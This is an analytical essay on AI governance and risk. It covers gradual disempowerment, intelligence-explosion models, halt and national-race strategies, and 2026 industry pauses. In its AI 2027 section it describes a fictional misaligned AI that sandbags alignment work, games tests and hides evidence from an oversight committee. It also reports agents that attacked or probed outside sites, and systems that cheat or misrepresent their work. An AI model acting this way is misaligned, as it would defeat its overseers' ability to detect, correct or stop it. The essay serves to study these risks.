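*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control even if nobody tries to take it from them. States need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers, which helps keep these institutions responsive to people. If AI becomes better and cheaper at the same work, competition gives each institution a reason to replace people, and each replacement may look sensible. Voters can normally use the law to restrain companies, but companies that earned most of the income would have more influence over the law. People might eventually be unable to recover their influence, even though no AI system had disobeyed anyone.

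Retired people are a partial counterexample. They do little paid work, yet in many democracies they have generous pensions and politicians court their votes. This suggests that the vote can protect people whom employers don't need. But pensioners live among workers who expect to retire one day, and their governments still rely on those workers for taxes. Nobody has seen a democracy in which almost everyone does little paid work.

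Oil states offer some evidence, because their governments can live off oil revenue instead of taxing their people's work. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth tends to make countries less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and reported in 2011 that it does not. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. The evidence supports a limited version of the argument, that losing the need for taxpayers is dangerous mainly where institutions are already weak.

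The Anthropic model also suggests that the danger would not be immediate. Even in the extreme scenario, workers receive 45% of all income in 2030, and a government that lost their cooperation would be in serious trouble. The argument for concern becomes much stronger if robots take over the remaining work.

It is also clearer that most people would lose control to a few owners than that humanity as a whole would lose it. If AI does what its owners want, the owners can still change its instructions or switch it off. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to weaken that power, because an owner who insists on understanding every decision will fall behind one who does not. That is plausible for companies in a highly competitive market, but it assumes that governments won't agree on limits that would let everyone slow down.

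These arguments about power also affect how a government should share the income. Korinek and colleagues mention universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, and universal basic capital, which gives everyone a stake in the income machines produce. In the model, either could make up for lost wages. But a government that no longer needs its citizens' work could cut the payment in the next budget. Taking away people's shares would mean confiscating property, which courts and other shareholders would have more reason to resist.

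## Would human-level AI soon lead to AI far beyond it?

AI research is cognitive work, so AI that could do most cognitive work could also help build its successors. Those successors would do more research and produce still better AI. But each improvement may be harder to find than the last, so an intelligence explosion might not follow, although I. J. Good thought it "unquestionably" would. AI development will speed up if the amount of research AI can do grows faster than the amount needed for the next improvement, and slow down if it grows more slowly.

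### The feedback, step by step

Suppose a company has a fixed number of chips and AI that does research as well as its best staff. Its software efficiency is the amount of AI work it gets out of each chip. If the AI researchers double that efficiency, the company can run twice as many of them on the same chips. They start on the next doubling with a larger workforce, but they have already used the easiest ideas.

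Economists describe how quickly ideas run out with a number called *r*. It is the number of times efficiency doubles when the total amount of research done so far doubles. If *r* is 2, doubling the research makes the software four times as efficient. Each doubling of efficiency then requires 1.41 times as much research as the one before. Since twice as many researchers are working on it, it takes only 0.71 times as long. For any value of *r*, each doubling takes

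2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the previous one. This table shows when the doublings would be complete if the first took 12 months.

| *r* | Each doubling takes | 2nd complete | 3rd | 5th | 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 times as long as the last | 1.7 years | 2.2 years | 2.8 years | 3.3 years |
| 1 | As long as the last | 2 years | 3 years | 5 years | 10 years |
| 0.5 | Twice as long as the last | 3 years | 7 years | 31 years | 1,023 years |

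When *r* is 2, the formula gives infinitely many doublings in the first 41 months. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026) uses an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who described a case in 1985 where the doubling times shrink even faster. AI takes over making computers faster, and each time their speed doubles, so does the speed of the AI. The first doubling takes two years, the next one year, the next six months, and after four years computers are infinitely fast. This assumes that ideas never get harder to find, which amounts to an infinite *r*.

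Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. The formula could still describe a period of very rapid growth that later reaches a limit. He also points out that models like this one describe a growing workforce rather than growing intelligence. They may understate what could happen, because AIs doing research could also make their successors more intelligent. But nobody knows how many doublings of efficiency would turn human-level AI into superintelligence, or whether any number would.

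### What could slow it down

Researchers need chips to test ideas as well as to run AI. Suppose *r* is 2, and researchers and experiments contribute equally to progress. If the company doubles its AI researchers but has no more chips for experiments, research rises by a factor of only 1.41. The next doubling requires 1.41 times as much research, so it takes another 12 months, as does every doubling after that. If experiments are the only limit on research, additional researchers contribute nothing, and successive doublings take 12, 17 and 24 months.

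More efficient software could ease the shortage by reducing the computing power each experiment needs. How much it helps depends on how big the experiments have to be. The same chips can support more and more experiments if researchers can test an idea on a small model and predict how it will work on a large one, but not if experiments have to grow along with the largest models. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, conclude from limited data that better software alone could not cause an explosion in the second case, but they don't know which case is true.

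Training also uses chips, and some ideas help only in very large models. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains only when developers use a lot of computing power. If the supply of chips stopped growing, researchers might run out of improvements they could use. Forethought assumes in its simulations that half of recent AI progress came from more computing power. On that assumption, a company that stopped adding chips would have to improve its software twice as fast to maintain its overall pace.

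AI may also be able to improve only part of the process. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows how this could produce a short spurt of progress. Suppose that training a model takes two steps that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduces the computing power for that step to zero, training still needs half as much as before, so efficiency only doubles.

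Training time also limits how fast AI can improve, since training a leading model can take three months or more. In the 12-month example with *r* at 2, the fifth doubling takes three months and the sixth just over two. If every round of improvement requires a three-month training run, the sixth doubling can arrive on schedule only if a single round more than doubles efficiency. Ord shows that growth can still be faster than exponential when each round takes a fixed time, but it can't reach infinity in a finite time. Developers can avoid some of the delay by improving a model they have already trained, although it is unclear how much improvement this would allow.

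### How large is r?

Chan and colleagues' paper contains the best-known calculation of how fast an explosion could be. Its authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's Jack Clark and Microsoft's Eric Horvitz. (The last three signed in a personal capacity, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026).)

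Chan and colleagues take their values of *r* from a 2025 study by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who compared the growth of research with the growth of efficiency in three subfields of AI. The central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, so each doubling would take less time than the one before. But the 90% intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, and only the last excludes values at which each doubling would take longer. Each doubling would take about three times as long as the one before if *r* were 0.38, and about 0.6 times as long if it were 3.21.

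Chan and colleagues use the average of the central estimates to calculate that each doubling would take 76% as long as the last. If the first took four and a half months, which is roughly the current pace, AI software would be improving ten times as fast as it is today after about 17 months. This assumes that AI does all the research, that *r* stays the same and that nothing else slows progress.

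The simple formula gives 82% for the same *r*, which is about 1.39. The difference arises because Chan and colleagues' figures imply that twice as many researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast. This is questionable, since they themselves warn that additional researchers may duplicate each other's work. If twice as many researchers only doubled the pace, the tenfold speedup would take about 23 months instead of 17. Chan and colleagues' loop would take about 29 months if it started from the slower pace that Cunningham and colleagues use, in which efficiency triples every year. These corrections add only months. An *r* below 1 would matter far more, because the speedup would then never happen.

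The estimates of *r* could easily be wrong in either direction. Ho and Whitfill measured research by counting the people who had published papers, which is a poor proxy if important ideas came from neighboring fields. Computing power was also growing rapidly at the time, so some of the progress they credited to research may have come from more chips. On the other hand, most estimates leave out improvements developers make after a model's initial training, and including them would raise *r*. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, had already concluded that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Both also co-wrote Chan and colleagues' paper, so the two publications are not independent evidence.

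Chan and colleagues also base their argument on the size of the AI workforce. They estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, per day. A model uses around 500,000 tokens on a day's worth of research, so the chips could support the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with a range of 2 million to 200 million. Thousands of people do this work now. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI will cost no more to run than today's models. It also counts all the chips that currently serve OpenAI's customers, and leaves open whether 20 million researchers would have enough other chips for their experiments.

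### Is the feedback already strong enough?

People still do much of AI research, so the formula for full automation doesn't apply to 2026. Cunningham and colleagues ask instead whether AI is already improving research enough to keep accelerating its own progress without more staff or chips. They measure AI with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

Cunningham and colleagues calculate that *r* is about 1, because efficiency and the resources for research have both been tripling every year. Each doubling of efficiency therefore requires twice as much research as the one before. It also raises a model's score by about 4.5 points, so progress keeps its pace only if a 4.5-point gain makes research roughly twice as productive. Their threshold is a 15% gain in research productivity per point.

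Each extra point actually seems to raise productivity by about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Anthropic released 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it was unclear whether AI made engineers any faster. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. At that rate, doubling efficiency makes research only about one and a half times as productive. If one doubling took 12 months, the next would take about 16 unless the company added people or chips.

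Cunningham and colleagues think the staff were probably too optimistic. If AI had only doubled their productivity, the gain would be about 4% per point. But they also believe that the gain per point has been increasing, which an average over 16 points wouldn't show. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, it would be 19% per point, above the threshold. Two of the researchers, writing for METR (2026), call the calculation "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

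### What AI researchers can do in 2026

People use "recursive self-improvement" to mean very different things, according to the same METR note. Some count any feedback from AI to its own development, while others reserve the term for AI that improves itself without people, or for growth that keeps accelerating. A company can therefore announce that recursive self-improvement has begun without claiming that an explosion has.

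AI companies publish many figures about how they use AI in their own research. The measures in this table come from Chan and colleagues, Cunningham and colleagues, and Willison (2026), who describes a chart from an OpenAI report.

| Measure | Result | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Research work AI completes with only high-level supervision | 1% in March 2026, 26% in August | Anthropic |
| Lines of code merged per engineer per day | About 8 times the 2024 figure by spring 2026 | Anthropic |
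| How often AI makes a better research decision than a person | 50% for models from 2025, 64% in April 2026 | Anthropic |
| Share of research computing spent on running coding models | Up 100-fold in six months | OpenAI |
| Median researcher's daily spending on coding agents | Near $0 in February 2026, about $600 in late August | OpenAI |
| Technical workers' own estimate of their productivity gain | 1.4 to 2 times | METR |

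All but the last of these figures come from companies reporting on themselves, and the last, from METR's survey, relies on workers' own estimates. Most of the figures also measure how much people use AI, not how much that use speeds up AI progress, and engineers who merge eight times as much code don't necessarily make eight times as many discoveries.

Anthropic describes the 26% as work that Claude "leads". It used its own models to classify the work, so the exact figure is uncertain. Even if the figure is right, the effect on the pace of research may be modest. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people divided their time among the remaining 74%, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. AI also helps with the rest, so the total effect could be larger, but in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic found no sustained twofold acceleration. AI can therefore lead a large share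 of the work while the pace of progress stays fairly steady.

In September 2026, OpenAI said that, by its own measurement, it had achieved its goal of an automated research intern, a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people choose the priorities. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 Astra still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days. Today's systems also sometimes disobey instructions, cheat or misrepresent their work, so people have to step in. An automated intern that needs supervision can still be useful, but a company running millions of them would have to hire a great many supervisors.

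Whole research projects are harder still. Chan and colleagues cite an automated system that came up with ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference, though workshops can have laxer standards than the main conference. Trehan and Chopra's *Why LLMs aren't scientists yet* (2026) draws less encouraging lessons from four attempts at autonomous research. According to Cunningham and colleagues, it found weaknesses both in research taste, the sense of which ideas are worth pursuing, and in carrying the ideas out. Anthropic's 64% suggests that judgment is improving, but choosing a sensible next step is easier than completing a project that other experts accept.

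METR also tested agents on a problem that people had already worked on intensively, the NanoGPT speedrun. Programmers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and 82 successive improvements have made the training 33 times faster. The Decoder reports that METR gave six AI models the already optimized code and a budget of up to $10,000, and that the models made only small contributions. METR's very uncertain estimate is that people need about $2,500 worth of work to make the training 1% faster, mostly because they spend so much time on ideas that fail.

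*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such an agent to a robot that helps in an orchard. Many observers think that AI agents are so far picking only the low-hanging fruit, which would explain why they seem so productive on a new project and add so little to the speedrun, where people had already made the easy improvements. This matters for forecasts because a company that gives its agents a backlog of easy problems may see a burst of progress that doesn't last.

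An explosion would also show up as a sharp rise in the pace of AI progress, whatever share of the research AI was doing. Chan and colleagues describe the progress of the last few years as rapid but largely steady. This is good evidence that an explosion had not started by September 2026. It is weaker evidence about 2027, because discoveries AI helped make in August 2026 may not reach a finished model for months.

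The evidence from 2026 therefore supports Cunningham and colleagues' cautious conclusion better than the view that an explosion is already under way or the view that one is impossible. Chan and colleagues accept that the productivity gains have not reached the threshold, but think newer systems are probably approaching it. Some of them work for companies that benefit when investors expect rapid progress. However, their paper also calls for governments to inspect those companies and prepare to constrain them, which is unlikely to attract investors. Better data would help more than guessing at motives. Cunningham and colleagues want companies to publish how they divide their research spending between staff, experiments and running AI, since outsiders can't estimate the strength of the feedback without those figures.

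### Would AI get better at everything?

AI could become far better at AI research without improving nearly as much at other work. Cunningham and colleagues consider this narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. Developers can train AI most easily on tasks whose answers can be checked quickly, such as making code run faster, whereas an AI system that designs drugs may have to wait for laboratory results.

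*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues that automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence, because nobody can get good at solving problems without a source of problems, and the only such source is slow, difficult contact with the real world. On this view, a company could automate all its research and still have to put its AI to work in hospitals and factories for years before the AI became generally superintelligent. For similar reasons, Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can build strong AGI in a laboratory.

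Reed is right that real-world experience takes time, but the amount AI needs is not fixed. A person can learn to drive in a few weeks, with far less practice than most AI systems need. If automated researchers found a way for AI to learn from equally few examples, a narrow acceleration could become a broad one. Cunningham and colleagues mention this possibility. Until such a method is found, extremely uneven capability is more likely, with AI far beyond people in mathematics and software while progress in medicine remains comparatively slow.

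### How long people would have to decide

The speed of the feedback determines how long people have to answer the questions that come after human-level AI. The AI Act's duties for hiring and credit software begin more than three years after the European Union adopted it. If a parliament passed a law on the day AI reached human level and the law took effect three years later, it would apply to much more efficient software than existed when it was passed. In the 12-month example, the software would be 4 times as efficient if *r* is 0.5, 8 times if *r* is 1, and 64 times if *r* is 2.

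Faster progress also makes small leads more important. A company four months behind the leader today can catch up before the gap matters much. If AI were improving ten times as fast, the same four months would equal more than three years of progress at today's pace. Chan and colleagues worry that a state could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, and that a rival who saw this coming might attack first. The scenario Davidson and colleagues describe, in which a plotter has sole access to the best AI, would become more plausible for the same reason.

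Some protective measures can't speed up as much as the threats. AI could help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, whereas people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each patient. Defenders may do better against cyberattacks, because AI can both attack and repair software, though an organization's procedures can still delay the repair. People would also have less chance to learn from mistakes. Ord points out that if each new model is much more capable than the last, society never sees the harm an intermediate model would have done.

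If progress is slow enough, people can leave some later questions until they have better AI to help answer them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) discusses which challenges people could hand over to an aligned superintelligence, and which would arise too early or leave too little time to act. People can probably wait for better advice on how to share resources in space, but they need to decide earlier who may halt a training run, because somebody may need to halt one before that advice exists. A safety committee that met every three months would be slow but workable at today's pace. If progress were ten times faster, the committee would have to review the equivalent of two and a half years of today's progress at every meeting.

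## What must be decided before AI surpasses people?

Before AI surpasses people, somebody has to decide who may build it, how fast, and who can make them stop. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) sorts about 400 research questions by how governments might respond to advanced AI, and is the clearest example of a research agenda arranged by scenario. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that began shifting its focus from alignment research to policy in 2023.

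They judge each course by four dangers. The first is loss of control, in which AI disempowers humanity in pursuit of its own goals. They think this would probably lead to extinction. The second is misuse, in which people use AI to cause a catastrophe, for example by making a biological weapon. The other two are war between great powers and a harmful lock-in, such as a permanent worldwide dictatorship.

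| Course | Who controls AI development | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Countries acting together | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | The American government | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | Companies | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Rival countries, each able to stop the other | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

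The ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgments and follow mainly from how they describe each course. This favors the halt, because they describe a halt that works. If one country secretly broke it, the risks of war and loss of control would be much higher.

### An off switch and a halt

Barnett and Scher would prefer that countries first build an "Off Switch", the laws, institutions and technical means to shut down dangerous AI projects anywhere in the world. If the political will exists, countries would then use the Off Switch to begin a "Halt", a worldwide moratorium on the most advanced AI until people know how to proceed safely. The Halt could last decades, though narrow AI for medicine and biology could continue.

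The plan depends on governments being able to find the chips and monitor their use. This is feasible for now, because training an advanced model takes many thousands of specialized chips and only a few companies make them. But if dangerous AI requires 100,000 chips when the Halt begins, and software efficiency continues to triple every year, about 400 chips would be enough five years later. Inspectors who started with huge data centers would then have to search ordinary server rooms. A moratorium would probably slow research on software efficiency, but Barnett and Scher still consider whether countries might have to dismantle part of the chip industry.

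Their questions for this course include:

- Which computers do governments have to monitor once a halt begins?
- What evidence should trigger a halt, given that a false alarm is costly and a late one may be useless?
- If an American president wanted to stop AI development tomorrow, what legal powers could he use?

Countries have given up dangerous technologies before, banning biological weapons and phasing out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Barnett and Scher admit that the comparisons are imperfect, because such technologies often had modest short-term benefits, while AI would be extremely useful to businesses and armies up to the point where progress had to stop.

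### A national race

In the US National Project, the American government directs the country's leading AI developers and tries to build superintelligence first. It then uses its advantage to stop other countries' AI projects. Barnett and Scher consider this plan reckless and find versions of it in 2024 essays by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

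They list seven ways it could fail. America could lose its lead, dangerous capabilities could spread, or a rival could start a war. Progress could run into technical limits. The AI could be misaligned, or it could work as intended without giving America a decisive advantage. The people in charge could seize power or be unable to agree on how to use it. The project must avoid all seven to achieve its aims. If each had an independent 10% chance, the chance of avoiding them all would be 48% (0.9 to the seventh power). The real chances are neither equal nor independent, but a plan with this many requirements can be likely to fail even if none of them looks especially difficult.

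Barnett and Scher ask how the government could measure its lead over China, since a developer can train a model to hide its abilities during tests. They also ask whether the project could aim for one strategic capability, which might require less dangerous AI than superintelligence does. Above all, they ask how the project would recognize that its strategy had become too dangerous. People inside the project may find this the hardest question to answer, because those who joined to win a race have a strong incentive to explain away the warnings.

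### Leaving it to companies

Light-Touch roughly describes the situation when Barnett and Scher wrote. Companies decide what to build, and the government may help them with security but otherwise intervenes little. This course brings economic benefits quickly and is less likely to alarm China than a military project. Some researchers think several competing developers would distribute power more evenly, though Barnett and Scher find the overall effect unclear.

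They expect governments to become more involved once AI can help design weapons. They worry that before then, companies will race each other, foreign spies will steal the companies' models, and somebody will release a dangerous model for anyone to download. Their questions include what companies should have to tell the government, how to reduce racing between American developers, and which capabilities the government will want to control alone.

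The main hope on this course is "defensive acceleration", which means developing defensive technology fast enough that powerful AI can spread without causing a catastrophe. The idea is associated with Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. Barnett and Scher object that the defenses would have to work against every weapon of mass destruction. A government can deter another government by threatening retaliation, but it can't deter a suicidal terrorist this way, so it would have to block the attack.

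### Threatening sabotage

The fourth course doesn't require a treaty. America and China each slow down because they expect the other to sabotage any AI project that goes too far, first with cyberattacks and perhaps eventually by destroying data centers. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) calls a version of this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. It is stable only if

time to detect the project + time to sabotage it < breakout time

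Breakout time is how long a country needs to get from the permitted level of AI to a decisive advantage. If breakout takes a year, a rival that needs six months to discover the project and three to disrupt it can still deter the country from trying. If AI starts to do most AI research and breakout takes only three months, the same rival would be far too late. Countries could lengthen breakout time by dismantling data centers, much as naval powers scrapped warships under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922.

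Sabotage also depends on AI companies having security strong enough to keep terrorists out but weak enough that rival governments can see what the companies are doing and interfere with it. Barnett and Scher ask whether security is likely to be at that level, whether sabotage would keep working as each side learned to defend itself, and whether leaders would attack a data center in peacetime. Even if they would, deterrence might not prevent loss of control. Two governments that had credibly given up seeking military dominance might still let their companies rush towards misaligned AI for profit.

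About a third of the 18 questions that Barnett and Scher consider most important apply to all four courses. They include how much computing power the most advanced AI requires, how to protect secret algorithms, and how to respond to an AI emergency.

### What the case for a halt depends on

Barnett and Scher list their premises in an appendix, which makes their argument unusually easy to test. A halt lasting decades makes sense if superintelligence could arrive fairly soon, alignment is very difficult, defensive technology can't prevent a catastrophe, and countries can agree on a halt and enforce it. Critics dispute each of these premises.

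Narayanan and Kapoor reject the first because they think AI has to learn slowly from use in the real world. They and Buterin are also much more hopeful about defense. Aschenbrenner's plan relies on developers solving alignment during a race, so it can't succeed if that takes decades. Barnett and Scher themselves say a halt agreed between countries is not politically achievable at present.

Much of their argument also depends on the premise that nobody wins a race to superintelligence. They think it would be about equally bad for America or China to get there first, because either country's AI would probably be misaligned and kill everyone. If alignment turns out to be easy, it matters enormously which government controls the AI. An American official who expects alignment to be easy and a researcher who expects it to be hard can therefore disagree about a halt even if they have the same opinion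 of the Chinese government.

The Off Switch requires much weaker premises. A government only has to think that it might one day want to stop AI development, and that it couldn't build the means to do so at the last minute. Someone who thinks there is only a 10% chance that alignment is very hard could accept that. The more serious objection is that an organization able to shut down any large data center in the world could also decide who is allowed to have AI. Barnett and Scher suggest shared enforcement and the same rules for every country. These would reduce the danger, but the countries in charge might still agree to exclude everyone else. Their case for preparing to stop is therefore much stronger than their case for stopping for decades, which depends on their pessimism about alignment being justified.

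### Ten votes in AI 2027

*AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, is a fictional scenario in which people must make this decision with incomplete evidence. The American company OpenBrain leads the race, with the Chinese company DeepCent two months behind. By September 2027, OpenBrain has 300,000 copies of an AI researcher called Agent-4, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person.

Agent-4 is misaligned. Its training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks, and outside a few areas where people could check its claims, it was rewarded for appearing honest whether or not it was. Agent-4 now plans to design a successor that serves Agent-4 instead of OpenBrain.

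When Agent-3, the previous model, adds random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies get better at some alignment tasks. Noise would normally make them worse, so Agent-4 may have been using some of its intelligence to do the work badly on purpose. Tools that examine Agent-4's internal activity also detect thoughts about deception and AI takeover when its work gives it no reason to have them. But these tools produce false alarms, and neither finding is conclusive.

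The safety team wants to stop using Agent-4 and have Agent-3 design a more transparent system. In October, a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the New York Times. The public is furious, and the government sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders. Worried researchers tell the committee that years of progress are happening in weeks, and that the project depends on an AI system that may be working against them. Others reply that the evidence is weak and that slowing down would give away America's lead, unless the government attacked the Chinese project or negotiated a treaty at the last minute.

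In the race ending of the AI 2027 scenario, the committee votes 6 to 4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain's quick fixes remove the warning signs but not the problem. Agent-4 builds Agent-5, which then controls the evidence the committee sees. In November, China offers major concessions in return for a pause, but the president refuses because America is winning. December is probably the last month when people have a real chance of keeping control. Agent-5 later persuades America to build huge numbers of robots and, according to TBPN Digest's *ai 2027 scenario could superintelligence arrive by 2027 and what happens next* (2025), kills everyone with a biological weapon.

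In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down. The government pools America's computing power, outside researchers join the alignment work, and OpenBrain switches to AI systems whose reasoning people can read. This produces an aligned superintelligence, but TBPN Digest notes that it is aligned with the Oversight Committee. Humanity survives under the control of a few officials and executives. Rodriguez and Cox describe the two endings as extinction and an irreversible concentration of power.

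Kokotajlo and colleagues think slowing down is the better choice, but they don't recommend either ending as a plan. They also consider it very plausible that nobody would catch a system like Agent-4, in which case the committee would have nothing to vote on.

The two endings of *AI 2027* start from the same capabilities and the same evidence. Paleka complained that two worlds in different categories may differ by a single decision, and the story is about such a decision. A real committee could use the scenario to agree in advance how much evidence would be enough to stop.

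However, the story covers only half of the committee's problem, because Agent-4 is misaligned in both endings. The committee doesn't know that, and if the alarms were false, America could lose its lead for nothing by slowing down.

Suppose the committee members think that losing the lead would be a tenth as bad as an AI takeover. If slowing down would certainly prevent a takeover and certainly lose the lead, they should slow down once they think Agent-4 is more than 10% likely to be misaligned. But DeepCent might overtake them and build misaligned AI itself. If slowing down would prevent a takeover only half the time, the threshold rises to 20%. A treaty would lower it again, because both companies would slow down and America could keep its lead. The president's refusal of China's offer may therefore be a worse mistake than the committee's vote, because America would have lost much less by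 slowing down at that point.

Several close competitors would make the decision harder. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes a scenario that better resembles the real industry at the start of 2026, with two other American companies only a month behind OpenBrain. If OpenBrain alone stopped, it would soon fall behind an American rival that might have the same problem with its own AI.

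### How hard is alignment?

Nobody gets to choose how hard alignment is. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes three cases that call for different work.

| Case | What is true | What is most useful |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Existing methods, such as training AI on human feedback, are already largely sufficient | Work on misuse, automation and shifts in international power |
| Intermediate | Catastrophe is possible, but a large enough scientific effort can prevent it | Find safe ways to train powerful AI and get others to adopt them |
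| Pessimistic | Nobody can control AI much more capable than people | Gather evidence that safety methods don't work and persuade the world not to build such AI |

If alignment is at the easier end of the intermediate case, Anthropic expects to make good progress by improving methods such as Constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow a set of written principles. If it is at the harder end, the best hope may be interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

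Barnett and Scher's four courses also look better or worse depending on which case is true. In the optimistic case, a halt mostly delays the benefits of AI, and the main danger of a national project is that somebody abuses its power. In the intermediate case, a lead over China helps only if the leader uses some of it to work on safety. In the pessimistic case, every course that ends in superintelligence is a disaster. Barnett and Scher's view is closest to the harder end of the intermediate case, because they think a solution is probably possible in principle but might take decades.

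The pessimistic case could look just like the optimistic one until somebody builds very powerful AI. Anthropic concludes that people should assume they may be in the pessimistic case unless they have good evidence otherwise. It therefore divides its research between making AI safer and finding better ways to tell how safe it is. If attempts to make AI safer keep failing, that is a sign that alignment may be impossible.

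Good test results are harder to interpret. Agent-4 behaves well in tests because it recognizes them, since they are shorter and simpler than its real work. A company that ran only such tests would conclude that it was in the optimistic case.

Anthropic's research program also depends on the company building advanced AI itself, because it argues that some safety problems appear only in large models. That argument is plausible, but building the models gives Anthropic a conflict of interest. In the pessimistic case, it would have to tell the world that nobody should build the product it sells. Outside researchers need enough access to Anthropic's models to reach that conclusion independently.

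### The argument over pace in 2026

In 2026, Kokotajlo's team published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a plan that it does recommend. Rodriguez and Cox explain that in this scenario, America and China agree to ban runaway intelligence explosions and verify that the ban is kept. Superintelligence then arrives in 2040, after a decade of cautious work on alignment and on distributing power widely. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports the call for a "verified slowdown", in which companies in several countries would develop AI slowly instead of racing in secret. Kokotajlo wants them to disclose everything except their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that outsiders can check their work.

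Governments would give up less under Plan A than under a halt, because they could keep developing AI. But inspectors may have a harder job, because they would have to distinguish acceptable progress from dangerous progress instead of just checking that nobody is training a large model. Barnett and Scher had already raised a related objection to earlier proposals for an international agreement. Nobody can yet reliably tell aligned AI from misaligned AI, so an agreement can't simply allow one and ban the other.

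AI companies were also slowing some of their own work. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company paused part of its training for two weeks in August after its own agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a pause of several weeks in some of its riskier training. In September, OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models, as the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026). The company promised to resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards.

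These pauses are evidence that companies will sometimes stop, but each company decided for itself when to stop and when it was safe to start again, which falls far short of a halt that rivals can verify. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported in February that Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer do so without a significant lead over its competitors. This is much the same reasoning that wins the vote in the race ending of *AI 2027*.

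Amodei's September 12 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed putting independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking international cooperation. Anthropic committed to accepting evaluators, and ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) reported that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same. This proposal probably advanced first because a company can invite evaluators without anyone else's agreement. But evaluators can slow development only if someone is required to act on their findings.

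Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, suggested that the industry didn't need to slow down together. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that he pointed to his own company's decision to delay a model. Companies wouldn't need to coordinate if each one delayed its models when necessary, but a company that delays loses customers to less careful rivals. President Trump opposed slowing down more bluntly, saying that America was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue* (2026).

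On September 29, Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, nevertheless signed a White House accord on superintelligence. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and has no legal force. It could make companies more careful, but it leaves them in charge of what they build and how fast, so America remained on the Light-Touch course. A few days later, Trump created a government "Super Intelligence Force". Whether it leads to closer control of the companies depends on what powers it gets.

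America and China took a first step towards cooperation on September 25, when the American government announced a regular dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Another exchange is due by November. Barnett and Scher ask which emergency channels could help rival countries avoid escalation. A verified slowdown would require the two countries to inspect each other's data centers, which the new channel doesn't allow.

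An agreement on inspections may be easier to reach early. In *AI 2027*, China asks for a pause when it is three months behind and afraid of losing, and America refuses because it expects to win. If the countries negotiate before either is confident of winning, both have a reason to accept limits that would protect them if they lost.

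## Which questions remain if AI goes far beyond human level?

A superintelligence could answer many of the questions people face at earlier stages, such as how to cure a disease or make a factory more efficient. Questions about what people want, and who may change the answer later, would remain. In a chapter of *Life 3.0*, Tegmark describes twelve outcomes that might follow the race to build AGI, and *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarizes each in a sentence or two. This table arranges these outcomes by the questions that distinguish them.

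| Outcome | Does superintelligence exist? | Do people survive? | Who is in control? | Are people content? |
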